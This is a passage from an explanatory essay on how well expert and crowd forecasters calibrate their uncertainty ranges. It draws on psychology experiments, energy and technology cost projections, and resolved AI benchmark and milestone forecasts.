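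People expect much more of experts than these results justify. McKenzie and colleagues showed the percentage questions to 136 other students and asked them to predict the coverage. The students predicted 75% for experts, but the actual figure was 44%. They predicted 48% for novices, which was much closer to the actual 41%.

### Expert panels with test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who specialises in risk, developed a method for collecting experts' estimates that also tests the experts. Governments and other organisations have used it to assess nuclear safety, volcanic hazards and the future of ice sheets. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each unknown quantity, and does the same for calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the researchers know or soon will. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested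 positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, and the average of the experts' medians was 533.

The three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Cooke's "statistical accuracy" score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate from those shares by at least as much as the expert being scored. A score near zero is strong evidence of miscalibration. The score is stricter than coverage, because an expert whose 90% ranges all contain the true values can still score poorly if almost all of those values lie above the medians.

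Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. They tested whether some experts are consistently better calibrated than others by randomly shuffling the answers among the members of each panel. If the differences between experts were luck, shuffled panels would look like real ones. Experts differed far more in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, and the probability of chance producing such a gap was less than one in a million. A forecaster's past coverage is therefore worth knowing, and an average over all experts is a poor substitute.

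Pooling experts' distributions also helped. When Cooke and colleagues combined them with equal weights and tested the result on held-back questions, its statistical accuracy averaged 0.54, compared with the 0.5 expected from a perfectly calibrated source. Each test used only about a fifth of a panel's questions, typically two or three, so it could detect only severe miscalibration. Still, pooling offsets some of the experts' overprecision because the pooled distribution is wide wherever they disagree.

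The panel data also help distinguish narrow ranges from misplaced ones. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 10,189 estimates by 698 experts in 40 panels. On a given question, the experts' medians tended to fall on the same side of the truth, so panel members largely shared a directional bias. Overprecision was more individual, since whether a 90% range contained the truth varied much more from expert to expert. Experts who agreed most with their colleagues about which values to include were more accurate in well-calibrated panels but less accurate in badly calibrated ones.

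As in physics, the errors had very heavy tails. Cooke computed the average percentage error over more and more estimates, but it never settled, because new extreme errors kept pushing it up.

### Sixty thousand judgments by security officials

The largest recent study of professionals concerns probabilities rather than ranges. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They were studying at four military colleges, and in most classes more than 90% of students took part. Each estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

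Statements the officials gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman scored each official by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.250. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.250. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their excess certainty cancelled out the benefit.

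Friedman also tested a short training that took two minutes to read on average. Before answering, a random subset of officials read that earlier participants had been overconfident, saw a chart of the results, and learned that almost everyone would have scored better with less certainty. These officials averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not read it, and 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.250, so the training closed about two fifths of the gap, but the average trained official still did worse than that. Friedman surveyed each official only once, so the study does not show whether the effect lasts.

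These results do not translate directly into coverage, because the officials judged statements written by someone else and could not choose how wide a claim to make. The test also cannot separate overprecision from an inflated view of one's own performance, as Moore and Healy point out about tests of this kind. Some of the overconfidence was a tendency to believe whatever the question proposed. When half of the officials judged a statement and the other half judged its opposite, the average probabilities summed to 110% instead of 100%.

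The officials were also answering quickly. Professionals at work have sometimes done much better. Friedman cites a study in which Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident across 1,514 forecasts. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, fell in between, and events they considered 95% likely happened about 85% of the time. Published AI forecasts are more like these deliberate efforts than like a survey, but the officials were even more overconfident when forecasting than when judging present facts.

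### Why people's ranges are too narrow

One proposed cause is that people consider too few possibilities. The psychologist Peter Juslin and colleagues have suggested that people recall a handful of similar cases and treat their spread as the spread of all the possible values. A small sample usually misses the extremes. Suppose a person recalls *n* comparable values and gives the lowest and highest as a range. If the true value comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to occupy any place in the order of all *n* + 1 values, and it falls outside the range only if it comes first or last. Coverage is therefore

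1 − 2/(*n* + 1).

Three recalled cases give 50% coverage and four give 60%, close to what many experiments find. Reaching 90% would take 19 cases, more than most people can keep in mind. The same limit could explain why experts' coverage is no better, since they know more cases but may still consider only a few at a time. It also fits the finding that people do better when asked for each bound separately, if each question makes them search their memory again.

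Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed a different cause in 1974. They argued that people start from a best guess and adjust it up and down to find the ends of the range, but stop too soon. Yaniv and Foster's data offer little support for this. Coverage was 45% for people who had to write down a best guess first and 43% for those who went straight to a range. This evidence is not decisive, because people may form a best guess even when nobody asks for one.

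People also pay little attention to the stated probability. Dorst and Mandelkern cite an experiment in which 99% ranges were not measurably wider than 75% ranges, though under a normal distribution they should be 2.2 times as wide. In the table above, coverage similarly stays between about 40% and 60% as the stated probability rises from 80% to 98%, except among the auditors. The comparison is rough because the people and questions differ, but it suggests that most people give ranges of one habitual width, whatever probability the researcher asks for.

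### Knowing that one does not know

In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) found that people give narrow ranges for a reason other than failing to realise how little they know. They asked questions such as how long a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia takes to get to work. The answer is uncertain both because commuting times vary from worker to worker and because most people do not know exactly how they vary.

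Suppose someone believes that 40% of workers fall into the most common band of commuting times, but is only 60% sure which band that is. If each of the other plausible bands holds 20% of workers, the chance that a random worker falls into the band they think is most common is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 20% = 32%. Someone who is unsure about the distribution should always give a forecast that is more spread out than their best guess of the distribution.

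In the first experiment, 594 people divided probability among fixed bands for commuting times, incomes, house prices, education and temperatures. The researchers drew the cities at random so that they could not favour tricky questions. They measured how concentrated each answer was on a scale from 0, for equal probability in every band, to 1, for all the probability in one band. The true distributions averaged 0.40 and people's answers averaged 0.44. Given how often people favoured the wrong bands, their answers should have averaged 0.24. People had a fairly good idea of how much commuting times and incomes vary, but they did not allow for being wrong about where the distribution lay.

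Telling some participants the median for each city made them more accurate, but the others gave answers that were just as concentrated. In the second experiment, with 672 people, the researchers told some participants the most common band for three questions but not for the next three. Without it, these participants did not spread their probabilities more widely than those who still had it.

The third experiment, with 960 people, narrowed down the source of the error. Half of the participants estimated what share of a city's population fell into the most common band, whichever band that was. They answered 42% on average, and the true figure was 41%. The other half chose the band they thought most common and gave the probability that a random person would fall into it. They answered 41%, but the bands they chose held only 28% of the population.

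The researchers also asked some participants how confident they were about which band was the most common. Those with little confidence gave lower probabilities, as they should. But those who were very confident gave higher probabilities than the other group gave for the most common band, which cannot be right because no band can hold more people than the most common one. Soll and colleagues conclude that people roughly average the two kinds of uncertainty when they should combine them. For example, independent errors with standard deviations of three and four years combine to a standard deviation of five years, but averaging gives three and a half.

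AI forecasters who extrapolate a trend face the same two kinds of uncertainty. The time horizons of individual models scatter around METR's trend line, and the trend itself may not continue. A forecaster who feels sure that the trend will continue may therefore allow too little for scatter. At most, that confidence justifies leaving out any extra width for the chance that the trend breaks.

### Accuracy against informativeness

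Yaniv and Foster argue that people who give estimates want to be useful as well as right, and that a very wide range is useless. They therefore reject the assumption that a stated range reports what a person believes. Listeners also prefer informative estimates. In an earlier study, Yaniv and Foster told people that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987 and asked which of two estimates was better, 140–150 or 50–300. Ninety percent preferred 140–150, although it was wrong. Speakers also have a reason to favour narrow ranges, because listeners can see at once whether an estimate is informative but may wait years to learn whether it is accurate.

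To reach 95% coverage, the median participant in Yaniv and Foster's experiment would have had to make every range 17 times as wide, which would often have made the ranges absurd. For example, a range of 200 to 260 million for the population of the United States would, once widened, have started below zero.

Dorst and Mandelkern develop this into an explanation of three findings that are puzzling if people are simply overconfident:

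- People give ranges of similar width whatever probability the researcher asks for. If they are really offering an informative guess, the unfamiliar phrase "90% confidence interval" makes little difference.
- People do not believe their own ranges. In one experiment they gave ten 90% ranges and then estimated that six were right. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, describe a similar study by Teigen and Jørgensen, in which people gave some of their 90% ranges only about a 50% chance.
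- Coverage improves when people give each bound separately. A range of 60 to 80 million rules out more than a range of 50 to 100 million, but "60 million" is no more informative than "50 million" as an answer to a question about a lower bound.

Dorst and Mandelkern also simulated people whose beliefs were perfectly calibrated but who valued informative answers. Even a modest preference for such answers made their stated ranges far too narrow, so low coverage alone cannot prove that anyone's beliefs are overconfident.

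Dorst and Mandelkern's argument explains part of the evidence well, but much overprecision remains when people have no incentive to be informative. By their own account, asking for each bound separately removes that incentive. Yet doing so raised the coverage of 80% ranges only from 39% to 57%, which is still 23 points too low. People also doubt their own ranges too little. McKenzie and colleagues note that when people estimate how many of their ranges are right, the estimate is consistently below the stated probability but above the actual coverage.

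The overprecision in Soll and colleagues' experiments is even harder to explain as a preference for informative answers. Participants gave probabilities for fixed bands instead of choosing a width, and the researchers paid them by a rule that gave the highest expected bonus for honest probabilities. However, the bonuses averaged less than a dollar, and participants in the first experiment did not see the formula, so a habit of giving informative answers may have persisted.

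One reader of Dorst and Mandelkern's post objected that people who understand the instructions, and earn more by following them, are making a mistake if they give an informative guess instead. Dorst replied that most experiments do not reward honest ranges, and doubted that anyone had found a way to do so. The interval score does reward honest ranges, so an experiment that explained it to participants and paid them substantial sums based on it would test the objection more fairly than most of the experiments above.

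### What this means for readers of a published range

A reader should not take a stated 90% at face value, whether forecasters narrow their ranges to be informative or hold overconfident beliefs. In the first case, the reader can learn more by asking them directly how likely the true value is to fall outside the range, but in the second, their answer will be overconfident too. The experiments suggest that both explanations are partly true, so the answer should be more accurate than the stated 90% implies but still too optimistic.

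The width of a range is informative even when the range is badly calibrated. Among people who gave 95% ranges in Yaniv and Foster's study, the correlation between the width of a range and the size of the error, both on a logarithmic scale, averaged 0.76. People could tell which of their answers were less reliable, though they understated how unreliable those answers were. Yaniv and Foster suggest reading a range as a prediction of the size of the error. In their data, the distance from the midpoint of a 95% range to the truth was typically about the full width of the range, whereas for a calibrated range it would rarely be more than half the width. Similarly, if a forecaster gives a three-year range for one AI milestone and a thirty-year range for another, the indication that the second is more uncertain is probably more reliable than the probability stated for either range.

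Readers can also misread a well-calibrated range. Rinne and Mazzocco gave 194 students ranges for a town's annual rainfall and asked how likely the next year's total was to fall within various distances of the average. The ranges all implied nearly the same normal distribution, but some were 95% ranges and others were as low as 60%. After seeing the wider ranges, students more often overestimated how spread out the possible totals were, or even treated all totals in the range as about equally likely. Readers could make the same mistake with an 80% range for an AI milestone, and forecasters can reduce that risk by also publishing the median and quartiles.

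The format of AI forecasts gives some reason to expect better coverage than in the standard experiment. The AI Futures Project states a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile, which resembles giving separate bounds. Cotra distributed probability over six fixed reference points, much as participants in Soll and colleagues' work distributed it over bands. For 80% ranges of this kind, the 57% coverage that Soll and Klayman found with separate bounds is a more relevant warning than the 39% they found with whole ranges. Both figures come from people answering factual questions in a single session, without the months of work and public criticism that go into a major AI forecast.

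## Past projections of energy and technology

The track record of energy projections is the closest precedent for AI forecasts. Energy agencies, like AI forecasters, spend months on models and publish figures for dates years away. Many of those dates have now passed, so researchers can compare the published ranges with what happened.

### US energy demand in 1990

The US Department of Energy's *Annual Energy Outlook* projects how much energy each part of the economy will produce or use. It gives a reference, a low and a high value for each quantity. The forecasters get the low and high values by running their model with different inputs, such as faster or slower economic growth. *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues, 1994) compared projections for 1990, made in 1983, 1985 and 1987, with the outcomes in more than 170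 sectors.

To put coal and electricity on the same scale, they divided each error by the distance from the reference value to the bound on that side. With *T* for the true value, *R* for the reference value, and *L* and *U* for the bounds, the normalized error is

*x* = (*T* − *R*)/(*U* − *R*) if *T* is above *R*, and (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *L*) if it is below.

If the reference value is 100 and the bounds are 95 and 110, an outcome of 130 gives an *x* of 3 and an outcome of 85 gives −3.

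The department attached no probability to its bounds, so reading *x* as a number of standard deviations requires an assumption. The analysis treats the bounds as a 68% range, which puts each bound one standard deviation from the reference value. This looks cautious if the bounds were meant to contain most possible outcomes, because treating them as a 90% range would make every *x* 1.6 times as large. But *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) points out that forecasters typically do not intend such scenarios to express probabilities. If so, the results show how wrong a reader would be to treat the bounds as an uncertainty range, but are weaker evidence of what the forecasters believed.

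Of the 382 projections that Hammitt and Shlyakhter later analysed, 67 missed by more than ten times the stated standard deviation. If *x* is the error divided by that standard deviation, the average of *x*² should be 1 for accurate ranges, but it was 668. Without the 67 worst misses it was still 15, so a typical error among the rest was nearly four times the stated standard deviation.

Even these figures leave out the most extreme cases. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, excluded 144 of the original 544 projections because they missed by more than 100 standard deviations, an error that uncertainty about the model's inputs could not plausibly explain. Many of these projections probably had ranges close to zero because the inputs that the department varied hardly affected the sector. In some sectors, the low and high projections were identical, so there was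 no range to test.

The errors fell about equally on both sides, so the main fault was narrow ranges rather than directional bias. Later projections did not have better coverage. Those from 1987 were more accurate than those from 1983, but their ranges were narrower, and the normalized errors followed almost the same distribution. The evidence comes from a single model and target year, so it is weaker than 382 independent tests would be.

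United Nations population projections had a similar record. Shlyakhter compared 1972 projections for 1985 with later data for 164 countries. He excluded 31 countries with extreme errors, caused by factors such as unexpected migration and politically distorted statistics. Among the remaining 133, large errors were still far more common than under a normal distribution, and projections for the 37 industrialised countries were only a little better.

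### A stated spread multiplied by an unknown factor

Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, explains these errors with a "compound distribution". It assumes that central estimates are unbiased but that forecasters misjudge their own accuracy, some much more than others. The derivation has three steps:

1. Let the true standard deviation be *t* times the stated one. If *t* is 1, the chance of a miss beyond two stated standard deviations is 5%. If *t* is 2, such a miss is only one true standard deviation away, and the chance is 32%. If *t* is 4, it is 62%.
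2. Nobody knows *t* for a particular forecast, so give it a distribution. Shlyakhter assumes that *t* is never below 1, is most likely to be close to 1, and becomes less likely above that, like the right half of a normal curve: *f*(*t*) = √(2/π) × (1/*u*) × exp[−(*t* − 1)²/(2*u*²)]. The parameter *u* measures how variable *t* is.
3. Average the chance of a miss over all values of *t*, weighting each by *f*(*t*).

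The table is calculated from the formula. When *u* is 0, every *t* is 1 and the result is a normal distribution. Larger values of *u* give much heavier tails, because the ranges with the largest *t* produce most of the extreme misses.

| *u* | Median *t* | Truth within one stated standard deviation | Miss beyond two | Miss beyond five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 68% | 5% | 0.00006% |
| 1 | 1.7 | 45% | about 25% | 2% |
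| 3 | 3.0 | 30% | almost 50% | 15% |

Shlyakhter found that *u*, which rises with overconfidence, is about 1 for physical and environmental measurements and about 3 for energy and population projections. When *u* is 3, a range that should contain the true value 68% of the time contains it 30% of the time.

The variation in *t* matters as much as its average size. Shlyakhter also tried widening every error bar for the physical measurements by the same factor, which amounts to using a single *t*, and this fitted the data very poorly. But even the compound distribution understates how often the worst energy errors occur. With *u* = 3, about 3% of errors should exceed ten stated standard deviations, but 18% of Hammitt and Shlyakhter's 382 projections had errors that large. The model also rules out ranges that are too wide, since *t* cannot fall below 1, so it would poorly describe a group that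 included some very cautious forecasters.

### Ranges built from past errors

Forecasters can set the width of a range from their past errors instead of guessing at their own accuracy. Kaack and colleagues note that the original energy study proposed ranges of this kind but did not test their calibration. They tested such ranges for 18 quantities in the *Annual Energy Outlook*, using data from 1985 to 2002 to estimate the spread of errors and the editions of 2003 to 2014 to test it. Their simplest method kept the department's reference value and put a normal distribution around it, with a standard deviation based on past errors. This method beat the published scenarios for all 18 quantities on a score that, like the interval score, penalises both width and misses. For natural gas prices and electricity sales, the scenarios scored only marginally better than the reference value with no range.

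Past errors did not predict the direction of future ones. When Kaack and colleagues shifted the reference value to correct for the typical past error, the forecast got worse for 16 of the 18 quantities. This result is a reason not to correct for a directional bias based on a short record like theirs, which covered only about 30 editions.

### Hindcasts of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied the same idea to the costs of technologies ranging from transistors to Japanese beer. They used hindcasting, which means picking a past date, forecasting from the data available by then, and comparing the forecast with what followed.

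Their forecasts assume a general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each year. Random shocks also push the cost up or down, and their effects last. The forecast extends the average past change from the latest cost. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the error in the natural logarithm of the cost is

*K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*),

where *K* is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, τ is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of past changes used. The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, which takes the forecast further off course every year. It becomes the larger of the two when the forecast looks further ahead than the data look back.

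Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from only six years of data. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large, so ranges based on it would have been about 1.4 times too narrow. The reason is that good and bad years tend to come in runs. A parameter θ represents this tendency, and the variance becomes *K*² × *A*\*/(1 + θ²), with

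*A*\* = −2θ + [1 + 2(*m* − 1)θ/*m* + θ²] × (τ + τ²/*m*).

Farmer and Lafond chose a θ of 0.63 because it matched the errors well, so the overall match in size is not independent evidence for their model. The better evidence is that this one value worked at nearly every horizon and that the errors followed the predicted distribution. When they estimated θ directly from the cost data, they got 0.25, which was too low to explain the errors.

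Solar modules, for example, cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over 33 years, the logarithm of their price fell by an average of 0.10 a year, with a *K* of 0.15. For 2030, τ is 17, so τ + τ²/*m* is 25.8, *A*\* is 66.2, and the standard deviation is 0.15 × √(66.2/1.397) = 1.03. The logarithm of the price should fall by 1.7, which gives a median of $0.15. An 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations either side, so its ends are the median divided and multiplied by 3.8. The same calculation gives the other rows.

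| Year | Median price per watt | 80% range | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.61–0.90 | 1.5 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.27–0.91 | 3.3 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.12–0.77 | 6.5 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.04–0.56 | 14 |

The hindcasts are somewhat easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. At horizons beyond 11 years, there was also some evidence that progress was systematically slower than predicted.

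Forecasts that extend a trend can be badly wrong if the trend breaks. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, describes a 1972 forecast that extended two decades of growth in American energy use at 3.6% a year. The forecast for 2000 was 201 exajoules, but actual use was 105. Farmer and Lafond did not model such breaks separately, but their data include several, so the errors they measured include the effects of these breaks.

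The main alternative to extrapolating cost over time is Wright's law, which links cost to cumulative production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods and finds that in most cases their errors have the same sign and a similar size. Switching methods therefore does little to reduce the error, and agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

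### Expert ranges and model ranges

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked two sets of cost ranges for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. Experts had given the first set in earlier years. The researchers produced the second from Moore's and Wright's laws, using data from before each forecast date. The model-based ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer to it.

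Both experts and models underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. Since this change affected several technologies at once, the six results amount to fewer than six independent tests. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, similarly notes in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covers a particular period and correlated technologies. The comparison is good evidence that the experts' ranges were too narrow relative to the models', but weaker evidence that forecasters generally underestimate progress.

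A forecast can err so far in one direction that the outcome lies outside its uncertainty range, as happened with wind power. In a 2015 survey, experts gave a low estimate of future wind energy costs that they thought had a 10% chance of proving too high. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* reports that most experts had not anticipated the fall in costs over the next five years, and that actual costs were below even that estimate. Onshore wind costs had fallen by 35–46% for each doubling of installed capacity, two to four times the long-term rate. By contrast, according to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of nuclear power's cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

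Experts have not obviously become more cautious. When Meng and colleagues compared expert and model forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were still generally narrower.

### Measured trends and uncrossed thresholds

The technology data are a usable starting point for AI quantities with long and consistent records. The clearest case is chip price-performance, the computation a dollar buys. Farmer and Lafond's data include 38 years of transistor prices, whose logarithm fell by an average of 0.50 a year, with a *K* of 0.24. Over five years, their formula gives a median improvement of 12 times, with an 80% range of 5 to 32 times. Computer memory had a similar trend but a *K* of 0.38, and its 80% range is 2 to 44 times.

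These ranges span 0.8 and 1.3 orders of magnitude, so a forecaster who claims to know the price-performance of AI chips in five years to within 20% needs a very good reason. Cotra's 80% range for the compute requirement is much wider, at roughly ten orders of magnitude. With a shorter record of ten yearly changes instead of 37, the five-year range for transistors would be only about a fifth wider on a logarithmic scale. This assumes the same *K*, although across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also had more variable costs.

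Forecasting when a price will reach an agreed threshold is harder than forecasting the price itself. In the solar example, the chance that modules cost $0.15 per watt or less reaches 10% around 2022, 50% in 2030 and 90% around 2056. The gap between the 50% and 90% dates is about three times the gap between the 10% and 50% dates, because if prices fall slowly, they take many extra years to reach the threshold. Lifland's range for the Automated Coder is skewed in the same way, so its long late tail is not in itself a sign of excessive caution.

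Forecasters of advanced AI also have to guess what threshold a trend must reach. Whether a solar module costs $0.15 can be checked directly, but nobody knows in advance how much computation, or what time horizon on METR's tasks, will be enough for an Automated Coder. Past errors in extrapolating a trend can show how uncertain its level in 2030 is, but not which level is sufficient or whether the measured quantity is the one that matters.

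Even in energy, forecasts are less reliable where the technology is new. *The structure of technological learning* examines equipment that makes hydrogen from water and finds that several defensible models project substantially different costs, even when they assume the same rate of learning. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a partial solution. Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex each component is and how much customisation it needs, rather than what it will cost, and then applied the rates at which costs had fallen for similar technologies. The projected ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power. The method works because many energy technologies have already gone from expensive novelty to mass production. AI forecasters have no comparable set of past cases in which a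 machine became able to replace a whole profession of researchers or engineers.

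## AI forecasts that have come due

Forecasters have made predictions on well over a hundred AI questions that now have answers, such as the best score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) by a certain date or the revenue of AI companies at the end of a year. Forecasts of when AI will replace engineers or researchers cannot be scored yet.

### Benchmark contests from 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the forecasts for June 2022 with the results.

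| Benchmark | Central forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results fell in the far tails of their forecast distributions, and the other two results were less extreme. Three of the four forecasts were too low, and the ranges for MATH and MMLU were also far too narrow.

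The forecast would have looked much better if the record MATH result, which came out on the day the question closed, had come out a day later. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% range, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, to predict MATH scores for 2026 using software without this limit. The score reached in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

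Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave similar distributions and did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters answered a month later than either. Their range contained the MATH result, but the MMLU result was again far above their distribution. Forecasters could therefore avoid a repeat of the first year's surprise, but two questions are too few to show that Steinhardt or Metaculus was calibrated.

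A larger test comes from a tournament of 111 questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. For each of these, Open Philanthropy checked at which percentile of the forecast the true value fell. Overall, the percentiles were consistent with an even spread, as expected from a calibrated forecaster. However, the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing hardware and the number of research papers, and these biases largely cancelled out.

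The same analysis suggests that the crowd's ranges were too narrow. When the crowd expected too much progress, the true value was more likely to be below the crowd's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. If the crowd were calibrated, only one in five outcomes below its median would also be below its 10th percentile. If about half of all the outcomes fell below the median, then about a quarter fell below the 10th percentile, instead of the expected tenth. The test for an even spread could easily miss this gap of about 15 percentage points, because with 69 questions it detects only gaps above about 16.

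Forecasters in an earlier and smaller Metaculus series were, if anything, underconfident on 23 yes-or-no questions about AI, though the evidence for this was very weak.

### Two surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay or folding laundry as well as the best humans. Alexander checked the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The experts' median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six, and only one outcome was outside their ranges. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

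Alexander calls these 90% ranges, but they are 80% ranges, because Grace asked for the years by which each milestone had a 10% and a 90% chance of happening. For 12 independent milestones, calibrated 80% ranges would produce at most one miss 27% of the time. Ranges with only 50% coverage would do so 0.3% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that these experts were less overprecise than the people in most laboratory studies.

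It is also provisional, because a milestone that has not happened counts as a miss only after its forecast range has ended. Laundry folding had already passed its median forecast date without being achieved, and it could still become a miss.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions and mostly new experts. This time nine milestones occurred earlier than the median forecast and none occurred later. Eight of the nine were outside the ranges, meaning the experts had given them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Three of the nine had already happened when the experts answered. For example, an AI had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the experts' median date for that was 2027. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, met five more milestones. The nine misses therefore reflect perhaps two separate mistakes: not knowing what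 AI could already do, and not expecting ChatGPT.

Alexander suspects that experts in both years chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for the difficulty of the task. The median forecast moved back by three years between the two surveys, which were six years apart. If experts habitually put moderately hard tasks five to ten years away, they will look accurate when progress happens to take that long, as it did after 2016, and badly wrong when it comes sooner. The first survey's good coverage may therefore be partly due to luck. The experts also gave inconsistent answers within a single survey. When asked in 2016 for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to classify unfamiliar images, they answered 2020, but when asked for the probability by 2026, they answered 50%.

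### The 2022 existential-risk tournament

Also in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group, gathered 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and some nearer developments. Some were experts on one of the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding results in earlier forecasting tournaments. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), gives the probabilities each group had assigned to results that AI systems then achieved. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

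| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these are the chances each group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one, an outcome given less than 10% was above the group's 80% range. By that standard, three of the four outcomes were above the superforecasters' ranges and one was above the domain experts'.

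The experts' forecasts were fairly clearly biased in one direction. Their distributions were wide enough to include three of the four outcomes, but all four outcomes fell on the high side. Shifting the forecasts upward would have helped more than widening them. The superforecasters shared this bias and put less probability in the upper tail, where the results fell. However, the four questions overlap, since two are about mathematics and the other two also test language models.

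The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. A general tendency to underestimate technology therefore cannot explain why they underestimated progress in AI.

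Individual participants were also no more accurate than two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule.

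Forecasts about biology, like those about mathematics, underestimated how quickly AI would progress. In a separate study of the risk of human-caused epidemics, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) found that in early 2025 AI had crossed a critical threshold that most of the experts had not expected it to reach before 2030.

### Stated ranges for the end of 2025

The best direct evidence on the accuracy of uncertainty ranges comes from a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Most had heard of the survey through the site's newsletter or social media posts, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Participants could add an 80% range to each numerical forecast, and Epoch AI later calculated how many of these ranges contained the outcome.

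| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
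| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

In total, about 702 of 906 ranges (77%) contained the actual outcome. In Soll and Klayman's experiments, by contrast, 80% ranges contained the truth 39% or 57% of the time, depending on how the researchers asked for them.

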